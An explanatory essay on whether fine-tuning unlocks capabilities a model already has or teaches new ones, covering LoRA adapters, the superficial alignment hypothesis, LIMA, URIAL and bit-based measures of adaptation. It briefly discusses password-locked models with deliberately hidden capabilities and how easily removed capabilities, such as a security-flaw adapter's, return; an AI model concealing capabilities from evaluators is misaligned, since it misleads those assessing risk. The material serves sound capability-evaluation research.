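# Fine-tuning that unlocks capabilities a model already has, and what remains when the update is removed

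## What it means to unlock a capability, and why detaching an adapter raises the question

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already been trained, usually on far less data and for a narrower purpose. A firm might train a general model on a few thousand examples of insurance letters so that it writes better ones. The training may have made usable something the model could already nearly do, or it may have written new information into the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. The difference matters to anyone judging what a model could do in other hands, especially when the fine-tuning sits in a separate component that an operator can later remove.

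### How a model gets its weights

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the word, or fragment of a word, that comes next. The resulting model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions of the same sort, since both follow questions on web pages.

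Post-training is the training a developer does after pretraining so that the model follows instructions, keeps to a format, declines some requests or works through a problem at length. It usually has several stages and relies mainly on two methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more probable. The answers may come from people or from a stronger model. Training on a stronger model's answers is called SFT-distillation.

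In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers to a set of problems, and a reward function scores them. This function is often an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right or whether a program passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable, commonly with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour.

### What an adapter is

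Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so undoing it requires a copy of the old ones. An adapter avoids this. It is a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the model's own weights stay frozen. The commonest kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheaper way to customise very large models. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which multiplies a list of numbers coming in to give a list of numbers going out. For one such matrix W, LoRA uses

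W′ = W + BA

where W stays fixed and only B and A are trainable. If W has d rows and k columns, B is a tall thin matrix of d rows and r columns, and A is a short wide one of r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is small, and the adapter needs r(d + k) parameters where W has dk.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, one for every 256 in the original. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, but it can shift the matrix's output only along eight directions, whatever the input. In practice, BA is multiplied by a constant scaling factor. B starts at zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the unadapted one when training begins.

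Attaching the adapter means adding its output to that of the frozen matrix each time the model runs. An operator can also compute W + BA once and store the merged matrix. Detaching means leaving out the added term, or subtracting BA from the merged matrix, which recovers W up to rounding error. Hu and colleagues intended this as a convenient way to switch tasks by subtracting one adapter and adding another. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and takes up 350 gigabytes, while one of their adapters for it took up about 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would therefore need about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

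### Which model comes back

People often say that detaching an adapter returns the "base model", but that term has two meanings. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, uses it for the model that results from pretraining, then "midtraining", then an extension to longer texts. SFT, preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and RL come afterwards. Users of adapters also use the term for whatever model the adapter is attached to, which may be a chat model that has been through all of these stages.

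Each stage of training starts from a different model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the later training of a small OLMo 2 model, started SFT from the end of midtraining, preference tuning from the SFT model, and RL from the preference-tuned model. Not every pipeline uses this order. The post-training lines followed in *Represented but misread* (2026) include one that applies RL directly to the Olmo 3 base, without SFT first.

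A pretrained model is one trained only to predict text, before any instruction tuning or RL. A starting model is the set of weights to which an update is applied, and detaching the update restores those weights. The starting model may be a pretrained model or one that is already heavily post-trained. An adapter that seems to unlock a great deal in a pretrained model might add very little to a chat model from the same family, because post-training has already unlocked the same capabilities in the chat model. Detaching the adapter from the chat model would leave the effects of that post-training in place.

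### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation brings out a capability that the weights already support, whether by a prompt, by intervening on the model's internal activity, or by training. Teaching is training that adds task information the starting weights lacked. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They point out that it is hard to see from outside because a model with a hidden capability and a model with none can score the same before training, and both can improve with more data.

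Suppose two models each score 10% on a test of translating Basque letters into English. Model A's pretraining text included a lot of Basque, but when given a Basque letter, the model tends to continue writing it. Model B's pretraining text included almost no Basque. A developer fine-tunes both on letters paired with translations. Model A reaches 70% after 20 pairs, while Model B is still close to 10% and needs 100,000 pairs to reach 70%. Twenty letters are too few to cover the vocabulary and grammar of Basque, so when Model A correctly translates words that appear in none of them, it must be drawing on its pretraining. The 20 pairs indicated which of the many possible tasks involving a Basque letter the developer wanted.

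One example can sometimes do this. Donoway and colleagues note that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct answers to "What is 2 + 2?", and that a single example may settle which kind of answer the task calls for. Early gains can therefore mislead, because many tasks have a format that is quicker to learn than their content. Model B would soon produce text that looks like English letters, and a lenient marking scheme would record progress even though the translations were still wrong. Real fine-tuning can both elicit and teach, and a single score combines the gains from each.

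It is tempting to map the distinction onto the training method, with SFT bringing out old abilities and RL discovering new ones. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that neither label settles the matter. SFT on answers from a stronger model can carry over behaviour that the trained model would never have produced by itself. RL, for its part, may only change how often existing behaviour appears. With the usual penalty for drift, the ideal result of RL is

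q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

where p₀ is the probability of answer y to problem x before training, q the probability afterwards, R the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The old probability is a factor in the new one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem once in 1,000 tries, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.1. The reward then multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 22,000, and its probability rises from 0.1% to about 96%. On a benchmark that would look like a new ability. If the right answer had begun at one in a trillion, the same formula would lift it only to about two in a hundred million, and in actual training the model would almost certainly never produce it, so there would be nothing to reward.

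The formula also shows why "could the model have produced this at all?" is a poor test. The answer is nearly always yes, because language models give nearly every string of text a probability above zero. Li and Liu instead ask what a model can produce in practice within a stated budget of sampling, search and training. They call an expansion of that range "capability creation", which is somewhat broader than teaching because a search procedure or an external tool can also bring new behaviour within reach. On their account, whether a behaviour is within reach depends on the budget, so one that is out of reach at ten samples may be within reach at ten thousand.

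Researchers disagree about what it means for a model to have a capability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say a model "exhibits" a capability if it performs the task well on representative inputs, and "possesses" it if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't supply the capability itself, for example by including a French–English dictionary. They acknowledge that their definition leaves out capabilities that only fine-tuning would bring out. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) say a model possesses a capability if a simple linear readout at some layer gives the right result, whatever the model outputs. A model could therefore possess a capability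 under this definition but not under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition.

### Recovery cost

In practice, we can avoid much of this dispute by asking how much effort it takes to bring a capability out of a given set of weights. A latent capability is something a model does not do by default but that somebody can get it to do with little effort.

There are four common ways to measure an intervention. The simplest is the number of examples, which is enough to distinguish Model A from Model B. The number of training steps, each one adjustment of the weights, more closely reflects computing time. Bits measure how much information the intervention contains, for instance the size of a compressed adapter or prompt. The fourth is the kind of access required, which is a category rather than a quantity. Some capabilities can be unlocked with a prompt that any customer could type, while others require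 fine-tuning through a provider's service or access to the weights themselves.

These measures can give different results. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a few demonstrations worked best with many passes over the same data, which adds training steps without adding examples. At four examples per step, fifty passes over 20 examples take 250 steps, the same as one pass over 1,000 examples. Bits and effort can differ even more. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of the finished program that adapts a model to a task, not the procedure that found it. A short prompt therefore scores low even if finding it took weeks of searching and a large dataset. That measure is right for someone who downloads the finished prompt, but it leaves out most of the work for someone who has to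 find it.

There is also no natural threshold below which the effort of unlocking a capability counts as low. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose one pair of program size and performance as the limit, and study the trade-off between the two. A useful yardstick is the effort it would take to train the same capability into a comparable model that never had it.

A related measure, the gap recovered, is the share of the score difference between the starting model and the fine-tuned model that can be closed by an intervention that takes fewer resources. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses a version that measures the gap from a pretrained model to a fully fine-tuned one. If a well-chosen prompt alone raised Model A's score from 10% to 55%, it would recover (55 − 10)/(70 − 10), or 75%, of the gap. The figure depends on how good the fine-tuned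 model is, since a poor fine-tuning run leaves a small gap that is easy to close.

### The operator's claim

An operator might train an adapter that makes a model good at finding security flaws in software, use it for an audit, then detach it and announce that its effects are undone. This is true of the weights, but whether it is true of what the model can do in someone else's hands depends on what the adapter did. If the adapter mainly taught the model something new, detaching it removes the added information. But if it mainly elicited a capability the starting model already had, that capability is still there, and the question is how easily someone else could bring it out again.

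Whether a model already had an ability also matters for judging risk. A model with a dangerous ability that nobody has yet found the right prompt for poses "a very different risk" from one without the ability, according to the plain-language summary of *Bits That Count*. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release.

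Any method that recovers a capability sets an upper bound on how much is needed to recover it, an amount researchers cannot read directly off the weights. A failed attempt shows much less, because a better prompt or training run may exist. Adapting a model with a few examples or a prompt sets this bound in terms of examples or access. Such results were the original evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining. Measuring in bits puts prompts, datasets and adapters on one scale, and updates to very few parameters show how small a change to the weights can be enough.

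Researchers can inspect a model's circuits, the subsets of its components that together carry out a computation, to see whether the fine-tuned model reuses circuits the starting model already had. They can also sample many answers from the starting model to test whether training led to solutions the starting model could not produce. When researchers deliberately hide a capability or try to remove one, they already know the model had it, so they can measure how fast it returns, using the original model as a baseline.

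## Adapting a model with a few examples or a prompt

By 2023, developers were tuning assistants on datasets of several million examples. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tried a thousand. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment, the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. On this view, a pretrained model can already produce a good answer to a question, among many other continuations, and alignment makes it produce the answer.

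They also drew the corollary that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model. Their experiments mostly tested this corollary, which concerns how much data it takes to bring out a model's abilities, rather than the hypothesis about where those abilities come from.

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompt-answer pairs totaling about 750,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). They took 750 pairs from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. They used no reinforcement learning.

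Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and that of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model, in 65%. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative because these systems had different pretraining, whereas Alpaca 65B was the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples. The workers still tended to prefer LIMA. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to sixteen times more training examples barely changed the quality ratings. Filtering the examples for quality raised the ratings by about half a point on a six-point scale.

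The conversation test may be the most telling. None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a dialogue, and when the researchers held ten conversations with the model, they judged 45.2% of its turns excellent. After they added 30 sample dialogues and trained again from the pretrained model, the share rose to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues seem unlikely to teach a model to converse if it had no prior ability.

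The 300 test prompts also covered far more subjects than 1,000 examples could, so most of the facts in LIMA's answers must have come from pretraining. The results are weaker evidence about capabilities, because someone choosing between two answers to a question about parenting is judging helpfulness and clarity, and may learn little about whether the model can carry out a long calculation.

### A fixed prompt and no training

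Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing pretrained and tuned models token by token. They had the tuned model answer a question. Then, for each position in the answer, they gave the pretrained model the question and the answer up to that point, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model wrote next.

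Over 1,000 questions, the token chosen by Llama-2-7b-chat was the pretrained Llama-2-7b's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens on which the models differed most were largely stylistic or cautionary, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". The models mostly agreed on names and facts. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

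This method makes the two models look more alike than they are in use, because at every position the pretrained model is continuing an answer that the chat model has begun. On its own, it might have repeated the question. The percentages also weight every token equally. In a 250-token answer, 7.8% is about 20 tokens, and one of them may decide whether the answer is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model adds up a bakery bill of $204, $160 and $330, which comes to $694. At the first digit of the total, the pretrained model's top choice was 8 and the chat model's was 6.

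If tuning mostly changes how answers begin and are laid out, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote one, called URIAL, that contains a general description of a helpful and careful assistant, followed by three sample questions and answers. The sample answers open by engaging with the question, set out numbered points and finish with a short summary. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and is the same for every query. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary questions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful requests for safety.

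Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 4.33 with the URIAL prompt and 4.47 in its chat version, so the prompt recovered 91% of the gap between the bare template and the chat version. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 3.33, 4.74 and 4.67 in the same three settings, with the prompted model slightly ahead of the tuned one. Mistral-7b with URIAL also beat Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, 4.63 to 4.44.

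Three examples cannot contain the answers to 800 questions, and a prompt does not change the weights. The results are therefore good evidence that the pretrained models could already write informative answers on a wide range of subjects, and that anyone who could write a prompt could elicit them. The scores also depend heavily on how the prompt is written. With plain sample answers instead of restyled ones, and no description of the assistant, Llama-2-7b scored only 3.18. Lin and colleagues said that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

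### Good style and right answers

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the experiments supporting the hypothesis relied on chat-style questions and on judgments of which answer was better. They trained one copy of the pretrained Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested both on new GSM8K problems. The LIMA-trained copy got 14.7% right and the maths-trained copy 46.5%. But GPT-4o, given the comparison prompt from the LIMA work, preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answer in 84.4% of cases and the maths-trained copy's in 0.24%.

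On questions that require combining two facts, the judge correctly preferred the task-trained copy, which was more accurate. But the maths result shows that a model can get a high preference score despite a large deficit in ability, and both LIMA and URIAL relied on such scores. Chen and colleagues measured a similar deficit with URIAL's prompt. On GSM8K, the prompt raised Llama 2 7B's score from 3.7% to 4.9%, while the chat version scored 23.0%. The prompt therefore recovered about 6% of the gap in maths, compared with 91% of the gap in judged quality. With the 13-billion-parameter model it recovered 43% of the maths gap, so the same prompt can help a stronger model much more.

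Raghavendra and colleagues also measured how accuracy grows with the amount of training data. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on sets of between 100 and 10,000 examples, as far as the data for each task went, covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy roughly followed a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is accuracy, D the number of examples and b a constant fitted for each model and task. If b were 4, sixteen times as many examples would double the accuracy. Over the same increase in data, the quality ratings in the LIMA work did not move. The law can hold only over a limited range, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

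To see what the extra examples were improving, they had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off by 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training data grew to the full sets of 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,700 multi-step questions. They also report that total mistakes in mathematics track reasoning errors (r² of 0.98) more closely than formatting errors (0.93), but this adds little because the two figures are close and they compared only a few amounts of training data.

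These results are evidence against the corollary when the aim is accuracy on a demanding task. They are weaker evidence about where the ability came from, because the curve would look much the same whether the extra examples made an existing ability more reliable or taught the model new methods.

Their experiment with news shows more clearly where the knowledge came from, because it used 100 events from after the model's pretraining data ended. Fine-tuning on the events raised the pretrained model's accuracy on two-step questions about them from 12% to 37%. A copy first trained on multi-step questions about older material rose from 27% to 55%. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model new facts, which rules out the claim that a model's knowledge comes *entirely* from pretraining, as Raghavendra and colleagues worded the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues had written "almost entirely", which is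 compatible with a hundred added facts.

### Changing only the output layer

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of post-training is a change of style. A language model processes text through many layers and ends up with a list of numbers, h, that summarises the text so far. The output layer, a single matrix W, turns h into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything in the pretrained model except this matrix and trained an addition to it, ΔW, so that

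(W + ΔW)h

gave next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of the chat model. The new matrix can change which token the model writes for a given h, but it can't change how the earlier layers compute h from the text. They called whatever the model gains in this way "superficial knowledge".

The table compares their results for Llama 2 with those from URIAL and from training on the LIMA examples. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, so a low figure is better. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

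| Model | GSM8K, correct | AdvBench, harmful answers | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, pretrained | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| 7B with URIAL | 4.9% | 7% | 41% |
| 7B trained on LIMA data | 5.8% | 84% | 42% |
| 7B, new output layer only | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| 7B, chat version | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |
| 13B, pretrained | 6.6% | 80% | 23% |
| 13B with URIAL | 17.7% | 5% | 50% |
| 13B trained on LIMA data | 11.4% | 82% | 51% |
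| 13B, new output layer only | 22.6% | 0% | 55% |
| 13B, chat version | 32.4% | 0% | 71% |

The new output layer removed all the harmful answers, and all the toxic text on a separate test. Refusing depends mostly on the first few words of an answer, which are also where the pretrained and chat models differ most. In mathematics, the new layer recovered 53% of the gap for the smaller model and 62% for the larger. Changing word choice can help there because the words a model has written become part of its input. Once it begins "To find the total cost", it is more likely to work through the steps, though it may still get a sum wrong. In the bakery example, the model with the new output layer laid out the calculation properly and arrived at $894.

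Chen and colleagues also designed the trained component to take another model's token scores as input, so that it could be moved between models. They trained it on the 7B pair and attached it to the pretrained 13B model, whose GSM8K score rose from 6.6% to 16.8%. With the same component, the 7B model reached only 11.1%. The component had never been trained on the 13B model, so the larger gain suggests that it added a way of answering to the better arithmetic the 13B model already had.

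The shares recovered could overstate or understate what pretraining had left in the model. Chen and colleagues trained the output layer on the chat model's full probabilities for questions from the same four benchmarks, including 1,000 from GSM8K, so some of the gain could be new learning. The unrecovered share reflects something the chat model does that a new output layer could not reproduce, but the pretrained model might have had the same ability in a form that the output layer could not use.

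### A weaker hypothesis

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to both sets of critics by restating the hypothesis. In their version, for many hard and useful tasks, a pretrained model needs relatively little added information to reach a relatively high score. They measure that information as the length of a program.

They reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that a high score need not be the highest attainable. A small update may take a model most of the way to its best score on a task, even if the last few points require much more data. This reply fits the wording of the original corollary, which said that a small set of examples could "sufficiently tune" a model. Raghavendra and colleagues read that as a claim that a few examples would saturate performance. But if a small set is sufficient only for a target that one is free to choose, the corollary no longer predicts much about any particular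 task.

They reply to Chen and colleagues that there is no reason to count only what a linear output layer can read. Retraining that layer is also inefficient. When they tried it on Olmo 3 7B, it needed a longer program and gave lower accuracy than other methods. If a pretrained model computes a useful intermediate result in an early layer but doesn't carry it forward, changing the output layer can't recover it, though a small change to an earlier layer might. We therefore can't infer that the pretrained model lacked whatever the output layer misses. But this doesn't affect Chen and colleagues' narrower finding that post-training changed more than the choice of words, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment only selects formats.

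The reply replaces the original claim with a weaker one. Zhou and colleagues made a claim about nearly all of a model's knowledge and capabilities, and about what alignment does. The new version covers "many" tasks, so no single task can refute it, and it doesn't specify how small the update or how high the score must be. It also doesn't imply that the added information concerns format. The rules of chess fit into a few kilobytes, so a very small update could still teach a model something it lacked. The new version's advantage is that researchers can measure it and compare prompts, examples and adapters on the same scale.

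### Eight wrong sums

In 2025, the argument that a few examples can adapt a pretrained model spread from chat to harder reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite papers from that year by Ye and colleagues and by Muennighoff and colleagues, alongside LIMA, as evidence for it. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) asked whether the examples had to be correct in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*.

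They worked with OLMo-2-1B, a pretrained model of about a billion parameters, and GSM8K. Their program inserted realistic mistakes into the worked solutions, such as a wrong operation or a forgotten step, and carried each mistake through the later lines. They produced 361 training sets by varying the kind of mistake, its position, the share of solutions affected and whether the final answer matched the working. They ran SFT on each set, then RL on the correct problems and answers. Their main measure was pass@2, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of two sampled answers is right.

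Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions gave an average of 43.61%, compared with 13.80% when every solution contained an error. After reinforcement learning, the models reached about 60% regardless of which solutions they had been fine-tuned on, and the lowest-scoring model was 1.83 points below the one fine-tuned only on correct solutions.

They then cut the SFT data to a few three-line examples that showed the layout of an answer and almost no mathematics. Some contained nonsensical arithmetic, such as one that gave 26 as the sum of 655 and 115. After SFT on eight such wrong examples and then RL, the model scored 69.30%. RL after SFT on the full set of correct solutions gave 60.71%, and RL without SFT gave 35.00%.

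The eight wrong sums taught the model how to lay out an answer, which agrees with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that layout takes very few examples. They cannot have taught it to solve word problems. RL still used all 7,473 GSM8K training problems and ran for 40,000 steps, with eight sampled answers at each. The mathematical skill came from pretraining, this long second stage, or both, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

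The marking accepted an answer only if it followed a fixed marker, so a model that had never learned the layout could lose marks for correct work. With 32 tries per problem, the model trained by RL alone solved 80.1%, and the models that had SFT first were less than ten points ahead. Much of the benefit of the eight examples therefore seems to have been in getting a right answer early and in the required form. Eight correct layout examples led to only 60.93%, more than eight points below the result with the eight wrong ones. There is no obvious reason why wrong sums should work better, and chance differences between runs may explain part of the gap. Misra and colleagues used one small model and one dataset, and they leave larger models and harder problems to later work.

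### Prior ability or fast learning

A few examples may be enough because the model already had the ability, or because it learns quickly. Suppose someone invents a notation, found in no pretraining text, in which numbers are written from right to left and the symbols 3 and 8 are swapped. A capable model might still do sums in it after five examples by combining skills it already has. If we judged only by the number of examples, we would call this elicitation, even though the task was new to the model.

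Prompting has the same problem, because models also learn from examples in a prompt. As with the Basque letters, the more important question is whether the examples could have supplied the tested content. Three sample answers on other topics cannot supply the population of Peru, but a model may well be able to work out a procedure from a few examples. LIMA and URIAL are therefore better evidence that knowledge comes from pretraining than that reasoning skills do. A useful control would be to teach the same model an invented task of similar difficulty. If that took just as few examples, we could infer little from the small number about what the model could do before.

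Under both explanations, a capability removed by detaching an adapter is easy to recover. Anybody with the starting weights and a thousand suitable examples can repeat the training, whether those examples remind the model of a skill or teach it one quickly. If the model already had the skill, many different prompts or datasets might bring it out, perhaps even eight wrong sums followed by RL. If the model learned the skill from the examples, recovering it requires those examples or others with the same content, so keeping the training data private would offer some protection.

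## Measuring in bits how much an update adds

A prompt, a set of training examples and an adapter can all raise a model's score on school maths. It is hard to say which adds most, because we can't measure an adapter by counting examples or a prompt by counting parameters, but all three have a length in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and eight bits make a byte. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of a finished adaptation in bits, while Donoway and colleagues measure how many bits a model absorbs from its training examples.

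### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task as a set of possible inputs, each with a probability, and a rule for scoring outputs. In school maths, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The complexity of task T at score d, written C(T at d), is the length of the shortest program that scores at least d on average.

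This program has to be self-contained. To solve 90% of word problems it would need some way of reading English, planning a calculation and carrying it out, so it would presumably be very long. If the program can use a model's weights, and their length doesn't count, it may be much shorter. C(T at d | weights) is the length of the shortest program of this kind, and

I(T at d; weights) = C(T at d) − C(T at d | weights)

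is the information the model holds about the task at that score.

These definitions extend Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No general procedure can calculate either that length or task complexity, but researchers can write a program, test it and conclude that the shortest one is no longer than theirs. This is fairly easy when the program can use a pretrained model. Without one, they would have to build the most compact maths solver they could from scratch. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore measure only C(T at d | weights) and do not estimate I.

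### Prompts, examples and adapters as programs

In the experiments, a program is a Python script plus a file of data. Its length is their combined size, excluding the model's weights and standard software libraries.

For a prompt, the file contains the compressed text. The script restores the text, places it before each question and runs the model. The compression uses the model's predictions, so a token that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. A prompt whose tokens the model gives high probability therefore adds very little length, and the same prompt can have different compressed lengths for different models.

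Training examples work in a similar way. The script restores a batch of examples, trains the model on it, uses the updated model to restore the next batch, and repeats this until the end of the file. It then answers the test questions with the trained model. Later batches tend to need fewer bits because the model has become better at predicting such examples.

An adapter file stores each trained weight in 16 bits. A rank-8 LoRA for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights, which take up about a million bits, or 131 kilobytes. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA also learns the rank and numerical precision each matrix needs, which can make the file much smaller.

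Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran each method with many settings and kept the programs that no other program beat on both length and score. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, the medium-length ones mostly sets of training examples, and the longest ones adapters. The methods therefore complement each other, and which one looks best depends on how many bits are available.

### How short the programs were

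The experiments used SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable rules such as "do not use commas". The translation metric was BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Without adaptation, the pretrained models got between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems right. The table shows some of the programs that improved on the pretrained models.

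| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 million bits (151 kB) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits (625 kB) | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | Translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU, up from 22.63 |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | 25 million bits (3.1 MB) | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 | GSM8K | 50 billion bits (about 6.2 GB) | 58.4% |

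The program that took Olmo3-32B to 72.2% is about as long as a short paragraph of plain text. If it used a prompt, as the shortest programs mostly did, the script took up 3,704 bits and left only 654 bits, or 82 bytes, for the prompt itself. That is far too little to contain a method for understanding word problems in English. Some of the gain probably came from showing the model how to lay out its answer, since models can learn a layout from very few examples.

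For comparison, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, but if the figure held for Olmo3-32B, its weights could store about 14 gigabytes, or about 26 million times the length of the program.

Raising the score further, from 72.2% to 78.4%, took a program with about 275 times as many bits, and even the longest programs did not score substantially higher. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that reaching the highest possible score may take considerably more information.

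The 6.2-gigabyte figure for SmolLM3 probably far overstates the information needed. All three billion weights take up about that much space at 16 bits each, so the program evidently stores the entire fine-tuned model. The training examples total only about 30 million bits, or under 4 megabytes, and a program that contained them and repeated the same training would, in principle, produce the same model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues themselves use this argument against a method that compresses fine-tuning updates to one bit per parameter, because the result is still much larger than the data behind the update.

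### Before and after each stage of training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the search with random weights, a pretrained checkpoint (weights saved during training) and a post-trained one to see what each stage of training contributes. The best score they found for Olmo3-7B on GSM8K was 1.1% starting from random weights and 67.6% starting from pretrained weights. On IFEval, the best scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. The random start does better on IFEval than on GSM8K because a model can obey some of IFEval's rules, such as a ban on commas, with nonsense words and no understanding of the request.

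Post-training raised the best scores further. SmolLM3 went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Post-training also greatly shortened the programs needed to score well. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, whereas post-trained checkpoints gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. Removing a maths adapter from a post-trained model may therefore leave weights that need only about 1/500 as much added information to do well as the pretrained weights would.

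However, Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the post-training of both models included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval. Some of the information that the program had to contain before may therefore have moved into the weights. They tried to separate this effect by adding two tasks, translation and e-SNLI (a test of logical inference), but they give those results only as plotted curves. The drop in length may also include the effect of midtraining, which for Olmo3-7B used a further 150 billion tokens. It does if the pretrained checkpoint came from the end of the first stage of pretraining, as it did in most of their experiments.

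### What a model absorbs from its examples

Program length counts all the information needed to reproduce an adaptation, whether or not the model learns anything general from it. Donoway and colleagues proposed excess description length (EDL) to count only the information that helps with new examples. They explain it with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob.

Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have the same one. They both have the starting model and the training recipe. Bob has the training questions but not the answers (labels). Alice sends him the first label, compressed using the model's predictions, and they both train their copies on it. She compresses the second label with the updated model, and so on. Each label takes −log₂ p bits to send, where p is the probability the current model gives it, and this number is the model's loss on that label. After the last label, Bob can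 train on the data as many more times as the recipe requires without receiving anything else.

Some of what Alice sends can never become general knowledge. A French sentence may have several good translations, and even a perfectly trained model can't know which one a translator will pick next. The trained model's average loss on new examples, L, measures how much remains unpredictable to it. EDL subtracts that amount for each of the n training examples:

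EDL = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ) − n × L

where each loss comes from the model before it trains on that label. An earlier measure subtracted the lowest loss that any model could reach, which is usually unknown. EDL uses the loss the trained model actually reaches, so researchers can calculate it from ordinary training records and a test set.

Suppose a model's losses on four labels are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, where a loss of 3 bits means it gave the correct label a probability of one in eight. Its final test loss is 0.5 bits. Encoding the labels takes 5 bits in total, the unpredictable part is 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits, and EDL is the remaining 3 bits. Suppose another model also starts at 3 bits and ends at 0.5, but its loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples. Its average loss is 1.75 bits, so encoding the labels takes about 1,750 bits, the unpredictable part is 500, and EDL is about 1,250. Both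 models' losses fell by 2.5 bits, but the second model absorbed more than 400 times as much information.

### Toy models

Donoway and colleagues use simple invented cases to show how EDL behaves, including one with random labels. If each label is one of eight equally likely options, encoding a thousand of them takes 3,000 bits. The model may eventually memorise them all, but that won't help it predict new random labels, so the final test loss is still 3 bits per label and EDL is zero. Researchers can therefore check their measurements by shuffling the labels in a real dataset, which should bring EDL close to zero.

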